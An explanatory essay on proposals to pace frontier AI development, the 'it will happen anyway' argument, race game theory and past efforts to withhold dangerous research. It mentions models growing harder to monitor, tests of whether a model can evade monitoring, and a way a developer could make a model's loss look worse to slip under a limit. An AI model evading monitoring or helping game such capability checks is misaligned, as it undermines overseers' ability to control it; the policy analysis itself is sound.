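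China might slow down without any agreement, because its developers rely partly on copying American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On this reasoning, if the United States limited computing power or automated research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers could do by themselves, which nobody has been able to observe.

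Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down, but none could say how far. Amodei's answer is to make the lead "as large as possible". A government that follows this advice can always find a reason to put off slowing down.

### The law Amodei proposed in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in some detail:

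1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it in-house, as well as before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
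3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It would block models that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

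Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and needs the latest one to start on the next. It can build about three a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce that to fewer than two. Now suppose AI cuts the building time to ten days. The company could build 36 models a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when AI does most of the development work, which is the situation Amodei fears. In practice the effect would be weaker, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

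The fifth principle brings Amodei closer to supporters of a ban than his language suggests. If the agency required proof that people could control a superintelligence, and nobody could provide it, no company could lawfully build one. The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same condition, but it also requires public support, and its ban would apply from the start.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is holding back general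 releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

These measures are modest. In the example above, a company that built a model in ten days and then waited 14 could still produce 15 generations a year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Nor was the delay new, because Anthropic had told investors about it in October, before it went public. The article still accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with enough access could check future delays, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

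### What he withdrew and what he kept

In January Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. He has since withdrawn the claim about slowing, at least for companies in democracies that coordinate with government support. In Part 2 he still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also still supports export controls.

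The change is smaller than it first appears. Even in January he thought export controls could give democracies some time to build more carefully. In June he was already calling for compulsory tests, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In September he added that developers should deliberately increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

His reasons for changing his mind are reasons to want more time, but they do not show that rivals will agree to slow down. Faster self-improvement might make agreement harder, because a company that carried on alone would gain more. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence about whether the inevitability claim is true. He also has not abandoned the expectation behind that claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January description of the coming transition as "both turbulent and inevitable",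 which is consistent with wanting to pace AI.

The companies' conduct is better evidence than their leaders' opinions. Anthropic has delayed a training run, and OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. If that report is accurate, competition does not force every developer to go as fast as it can all the time. But Anthropic's delay has lasted only weeks so far, and both companies intend to continue. Such delays affect when superintelligence might arrive but do not show that anyone could prevent it.

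### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise the limits as they grew more confident in their safety methods and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

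Amodei believes that developers can make AI safe if they are careful enough. Altman and Brockman worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. But they do not propose a ban, because their limits would let AI surpass people by an agreed margin. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide how large that margin should be.

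They suggest measuring it with perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well it predicts the actual next token. Suppose a text continues "on the mat", and the model gave "on" a probability of 1/4, "the" 1/2 and "mat" 1/8. The inverses of these probabilities are 4, 2 and 8, and their product is 64. Because there are three words, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

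Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures the day before Altman and Brockman's statement. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small reductions in loss can accompany very large gains in ability.

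Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge between scores of 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit. The score also doesn't compare a model with people, so someone would still have to work out which score corresponded to the distance from human ability that society had accepted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

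### Jared Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic (not the Jerry Kaplan who doubts the concept of superintelligence), published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself.

His main objection is that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

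| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already conceded in the post, which Mint's *Explained* quotes, that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without reducing its perplexity.

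Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and a single such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this, but might miss a subtler trick or struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

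Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will learn to pursue the wrong things. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results.

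A limit on loss would also leave companies free to look for better training methods, a problem from Kaplan's reply that Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and his co-authors warn that unused methods would pile up, and that a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still think OpenAI's proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could correct a flawed standard once it was in place.

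### What companies and governments have promised together

The joint promises made so far are much weaker than any of these proposals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

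American companies have also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Alexandr Wang of Meta is probably referring to this accord when he says Meta's peers signed the "SI Accords". Amodei writes that it recommends industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An OpenAI statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on thezvi, describes an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices. A company could keep these commitments without slowing down.

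### "You hit the brakes"

Supporters of a ban think pacing only delays the disaster a little. Bernie Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Amodei would answer that the extra time lets researchers find a way to prevent the disaster. A waiting period can't guarantee that, because it would end after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it, even if researchers had learned nothing. Amodei's fifth principle would go further by blocking a model until the required safeguards were in place.

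That principle works only if officials can tell which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Companies might then continue just as dangerously, but with official approval. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

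The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He points out that the main companies already test their models, so a legal duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. A company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed nothing. He also thinks evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei's worry about China would not apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much that worry explains his opposition to pausing.

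Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, liked the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now opposes broad limits on state laws and has promised to make his five principles a priority. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

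### Protection for the leading companies

Other critics think the proposals would do too much and would mainly benefit the leading companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can pay for compliance and influence the rules more easily than small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint and added that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would control AI. Mark Zuckerberg said that companies should police themselves without a cartel. Ed Dowd, a former fund manager, objected that open-source rivals would have to meet standards written by the leading companies.

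The risk is real, but it varies by principle. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost money, which would burden a small company more than Anthropic. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most. Amodei writes that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the others could close much of the gap during a 90-day wait.

The law's effect depends on which companies it covers. Hot Air cites a complaint that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would apply to any model trained with 10^25 operations, when today's frontier models supposedly use about 10^27. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If the complaint is right, the draft would cover many companies far behind the leaders. But Faisal reports that Anthropic has since disclosed using fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including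 some that advanced the frontier. A threshold high enough to spare smaller companies could therefore miss some of the most capable models, which is a good reason to base the rules on what a model can do.

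## Does "it will happen anyway" excuse less restraint?

Waiting periods, thresholds and treaties are worth arguing about only if restraint can achieve something. Many people who work on AI doubt that it can, because they expect somebody to build superintelligence no matter what they do themselves. Critics reply that even if this expectation is correct, it would not justify carrying on, and that repeating it may help make it come true.

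### What a prediction leaves open

Someone will almost certainly commit a murder in London next year, but that gives nobody permission to commit one. It also doesn't make the law against murder pointless, since there would be more murders without it. Likewise, even if someone will build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone is permitted to build it or that rules are useless.

The comparison with murder is less helpful for judging how well a law has to work. A law that prevented nine murders in ten would be a great success, but one that stopped nine in ten attempts to build an uncontrollable superintelligence might achieve little, because a single successful attempt could cause a disaster. Supporters of restriction therefore have to show that a law would delay the first success long enough to be useful, or make it safer when it came.

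People also argue that because something will happen eventually, it may as well happen now. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" and suggests attaching a number of years to any claim of inevitability, so that evidence can count against it. Borretti thinks claims of inevitability within the next five or ten years are false, because so few companies and researchers can advance the frontier.

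People who reason from "it will happen anyway" to "I may build it" usually assume that their own restraint would change nothing important, and that an act is wrong only if it makes things turn out worse. Philosophers have questioned both assumptions, mostly with examples about weapons.

### The normal excuse

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Silk 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). This defence, known as the replaceability argument, is historically plausible because several people often make the same discovery. But Hinton was one of the few who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest, so the methods might have arrived years later without him. By calling the defence an excuse, he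 also suggested that it didn't entirely satisfy him.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would do the work anyway. Glover noted that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and few people would accept the excuse from them. Yet he found the argument hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

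Glover doubted that asking what would happen if everyone did the same helps to answer the "it will happen anyway" argument. He cited another philosopher, David Lyons, who had argued that the question has to describe the act in full. Here the full description is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it". If everyone in that position took the job, the research would go on as it would have anyway, so asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about one person.

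Glover had a better reply to people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. Later they develop scruples, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls, which hold 100 beans each. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Suppose, similarly, that 2,000 researchers together bring superintelligence a year closer. Each accounts on average for a little over four hours, which matter if the year does, even though nobody would notice them.

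That does not answer a researcher who would be replaced immediately, since his refusal might then make no difference. Glover looked at side effects in such cases. The scientist who turns down the weapons job could do something more useful, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research, whereas a refusal on principle may discourage them a little. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to do it badly, he will have to lie constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

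These effects are real, but Glover admitted that they do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers would influence almost nobody by refusing, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would influence far more people. On this reasoning, Hinton's excuse was weaker than a junior colleague's would have been, because more people would have paid attention if he had stopped.

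### George and Rotblat

Bernard Williams published a similar example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), two years before Glover. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes, and says that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more energetically. If only consequences count, George should obviously accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

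Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others will do if they refuse. In his view, telling George that he must set aside his deepest convictions because of another man's zeal attacks George's integrity. Someone who cares only about consequences can reply that George is protecting his own conscience while other people suffer the results. Forecasts about AI can't settle this disagreement, which is about moral responsibility in general.

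The founders of a safety-minded AI company may see themselves in George's position, since they think someone more careless would otherwise lead the field. But George would fill a post that already exists and work more slowly than the person who would otherwise take it, while a new AI company adds a competitor and usually tries to go faster. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team tends to make every team less careful. The company would have to show that its better safety practices outweigh the pressure it puts on its competitors.

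Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a choice of this kind. In a 1985 passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he explained that he joined the atomic bomb project because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using such a bomb. He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons.

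Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. In an extract from his essay, published as *Rotblat Account*, he says the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

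The authorities made sure that Rotblat's departure could have little effect on his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A defender of the normal excuse might say that his departure achieved nothing because it did not stop the bomb, but nobody at Los Alamos could follow an example they did not know about. After the war he moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons.

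He had also joined the work on the bomb because he thought Germany might build one, and he left when he no longer believed this. An AI developer who says "we must build it because others will" could likewise be asked what evidence about the others would make it stop.

### When the excuse has force

"It will happen anyway" works best as an excuse for someone whose replacement would do the same work, just as soon and no more carefully, and whose refusal nobody would copy. That probably describes many junior engineers at large AI companies, but it is much less true of the most sought-after researchers. One company reportedly offered a single person more than a billion dollars, which suggests it did not think it could easily find someone else as good.

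The excuse that "it will happen anyway" is weaker still for a whole company. If a leading developer stopped, its rivals might need months to catch up, and that time could be useful for safety research. The excuse is weakest for governments, because they can restrict every company in their territory and negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere.

The excuse can also be true of each party but not of all of them together. If five companies each say that the other four would carry on, each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but all five could still stop together. Whether they would depends partly on what each expects the others to do, and what people say about inevitability affects those expectations.

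### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Glover's essay describes some side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Robert Merton had already named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described a healthy bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He also mentioned two countries that believe war is inevitable and arm themselves against each other until it comes. Afterwards, the people who predicted the outcome cite it as proof that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

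Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes two tests for whether a prediction is self-fulfilling. Changing the belief must change the outcome, and at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their belief caused it. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count their case. Rival AI companies may be more like these drivers than like depositors in a bank run, since their leaders say openly that they race because others do, though knowing this would not free them from the race.

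A game with two laboratories shows when such beliefs matter. Each laboratory decides whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the value of each outcome to your laboratory, and the other laboratory's values mirror them.

| Your choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability you assign to the other laboratory holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above 0.5.

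Suppose you start with *q* at 0.6. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so you hold back. Then you hear so many people call superintelligence inevitable that you lower *q* to 0.4. Now holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so you race. If the other laboratory reasons the same way, you each get 1 instead of 4, though only your expectations have changed, not the technology or the rewards. The talk had this effect because *q* started close to 0.5. If it had fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, both laboratories would still have held back.

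If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always 1 more than holding back. You race whatever you expect the other laboratory to do, so claims that the race is inevitable don't change your choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. With the original reward of 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

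The race is not inevitable even in the prisoner's dilemma. If a government imposed a fine worth 2 on any laboratory that raced, racing would be worth 4*q* − 1, and holding back would always be better. Laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the rewards in this way, while those in a stag hunt may need only reassurance that the others will hold back.

### Which game AI resembles

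Whether "it will happen anyway" excuses less restraint depends mostly on what a laboratory would gain by racing alone. In the game above, the larger that gain, the more confident the laboratory must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a reward of 3.5, holding back is better only if *q* is above two thirds, and at 4 or more it is never better.

People who think nobody can control a superintelligence should rate the reward for winning very low, since the winner would perish with everyone else. Borretti makes this point about China, whose leaders have as much reason as anyone to avoid destroying themselves. People who expect the winner to control its superintelligence, and through it everyone else, should rate the reward very high. The builders' view of the danger therefore determines which game they think they are playing. Two governments could disagree about this,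 and one that sees a prisoner's dilemma will race even if its rival would rather cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies would prefer joint restraint. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at all the major Western AI companies, asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. The request fits either game, because the employees may want reassurance or enforcement. OpenAI's report that it paused work on its strongest models in September, despite the cost, fits the stag hunt better, though one short pause is weak evidence.

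Companies in one country and rival countries may also be playing different games. Legislators can solve either game among companies by passing a national law that punishes those that race, but no one can fine the United States or China in the same way. Talk of inevitability might therefore do most of its damage by persuading legislators that penalties would be useless.

### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in six hearings on AI that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Industry witnesses and senators alike often said that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it.

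William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach argues that this thinking made senators dismiss laws that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

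The study shows that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators learned to talk that way from the executives. Booker made his remark in the first hearing, before Dally made his in the third. Blumenthal's comparison to a gold rush can also be an argument for regulation. That September he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, so his doubts about a pause had not turned him against regulation. Leach does not measure how often each idea came up or compare these hearings with others. Industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, because the paper counts ten of 16 participants as industry in one place but counts 21 witnesses in another.

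Opponents of the AI industry can also sound fatalistic. *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev for a 2025 conference on AI ethics, compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who celebrates faster technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each manifesto treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy its writers favour, and they think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider.

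But "disaster will follow unless we act" is a call to action, unlike "it will happen whatever we do". A doctor who says a patient will die without surgery believes surgery could prevent the death. Three texts are also a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Neither study shows that talk of inevitability has changed a law.

### The race against a German bomb

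The history of the atomic bomb offers better evidence that belief in a race can drive a technology forward. Scientists and administrators on the Manhattan Project firmly believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. His warning also supported the faster programme he already wanted.

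Germany decided not to make an atomic bomb a priority at about the time the United States decided to build one. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. In November investigators found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that German work had never got beyond research, but the last fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium and the American bomb was nearly ready.

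By Biggs's tests, the belief was not self-fulfilling, because American work did not cause Germany to build a bomb. But the belief may have helped start a different race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. The article accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. It also describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four and the American total at about 40.

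Today's AI race is not imaginary in the same way, since anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it. But unreleased models and government intentions are harder to observe, so Groves's standard of proof would be dangerous. A government that keeps racing until it is certain that no rival is racing will hardly ever stop, because it can always imagine a secret project.

### Wang and the charge of lazy thinking

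Some criticism of the claim that superintelligence is inevitable has come from within the industry. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, complained of "lazy thinking" among AI developers who hold that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is to make it safe. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever.

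Yet the same post opened by saying that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap. The two statements are compatible if Wang meant that superintelligence will come but people can still choose what kind they get and how much of society to hand over to it. He did not suggest leaving it unbuilt. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he also didn't say whether Meta was on the default path. Meta's statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, promises people superintelligence "in the next few years" and treats who will have access to it as one of the main remaining questions. Wang did say that Mark Zuckerberg wants all AI companies, including Meta, to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. That would be a real change of path if Meta kept to it.

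Critics outside the industry are more suspicious. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the forecasts of people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of a terrible machine while building it, they present themselves as indispensable guardians who need vast investment and little regulation. In his view, this draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, also advises people to notice who says AI's dominance is inevitable, since AI companies profit when customers believe they have no choice.

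A speaker's stake in a prediction is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Altman and Musk have also called for regulation at times, which fits O'Sullivan's account less well. Eisikovits concedes that the argument from rivalry has force in national security, though he thinks it leads governments to neglect arms control. He cites American schools that banned smartphones, after years when the devices seemed unavoidable, as proof that people can change course. But the bans changed how children use phones and didn't stop companies from making them.

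Borretti argues that people who are certain that superintelligence is coming may stop looking for ways to avoid it. Executives conclude that they must build it first, and security officials conclude that their country must win the race. Safety researchers spend their time looking for a way to make it turn out well, and may not notice if there isn't one.

### Why people might say it anyway

Belief that superintelligence is coming can also lead to more restraint, just as a town that expects a flood builds a wall. Many people came to support a ban because they thought companies might soon build superintelligence, and someone who thinks it is centuries away has little reason to inspect data centres. Amodei now wants to slow down partly because he expects powerful AI so soon. Merton noted in passing that some predictions, which he called "suicidal" prophecies, fail because people hear them and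 act differently. A forecast of uncontrolled superintelligence could be one, provided the people who hear it believe they can still prevent it.

It would also be wrong in principle to hide a forecast that someone will very probably build superintelligence within ten years because it might encourage a race. Governments need accurate forecasts to prepare, and would have good reason to distrust experts who had concealed one. According to the class notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's essay raises a similar difficulty about the idea that one person's act makes no difference. People would use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour, and one proposed solution is for the few who understand it to keep it secret. That would be a poor way to run a public debate about AI, since somebody would have to decide which truths the public could safely hear.

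The rumour in Merton's parable did harm because it was false, and a claim that superintelligence is inevitable also goes beyond the evidence. Instead of claiming certainty or staying silent, a forecaster can give a probability, a date and the conditions on which they depend, such as governments not intervening. A chief executive who makes the same forecast is partly announcing a plan, because the company's conduct will help decide whether it comes true. Listeners can reasonably ask what the company would do if its rivals agreed to stop. If AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, a believable promise to stop alongside its rivals could be enough to change what they do.

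## Has dangerous research been stopped before?

A promise to stop is easier to believe if people have kept similar promises before. Scientists and governments have often tried to hold back research they thought dangerous. One attempt collapsed within weeks, while another has held since the 1990s. These cases test the general claim that nobody can stop the search for knowledge, though they can't settle whether anyone will build superintelligence.

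### Szilard and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking an atomic nucleus released two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and the patent did neither. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, that the leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he was after money.

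The matter became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York that scientists in Germany had split uranium. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming that it was real. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

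Szilard kept trying, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split nucleus released, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. At the end of March his friends cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Several American laboratories and leading British physicists agreed to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

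Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. If someone else published first, he might lose the credit and the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees. An apparent leak also helped to ruin the plan, though accounts differ on what it was. An American news release had wrongly suggested that the crucial results were already out, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, attributes the failure to a letter that an American journal had printed before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

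On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each nucleus releases three to four neutrons when it splits. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Secrecy worked a year later. In June 1940, as France fell to the German army, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. The government took no part. Fermi had already agreed, under protest, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so is a good material for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the alternative, a rare form of hydrogen. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably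 have changed the course of the war.

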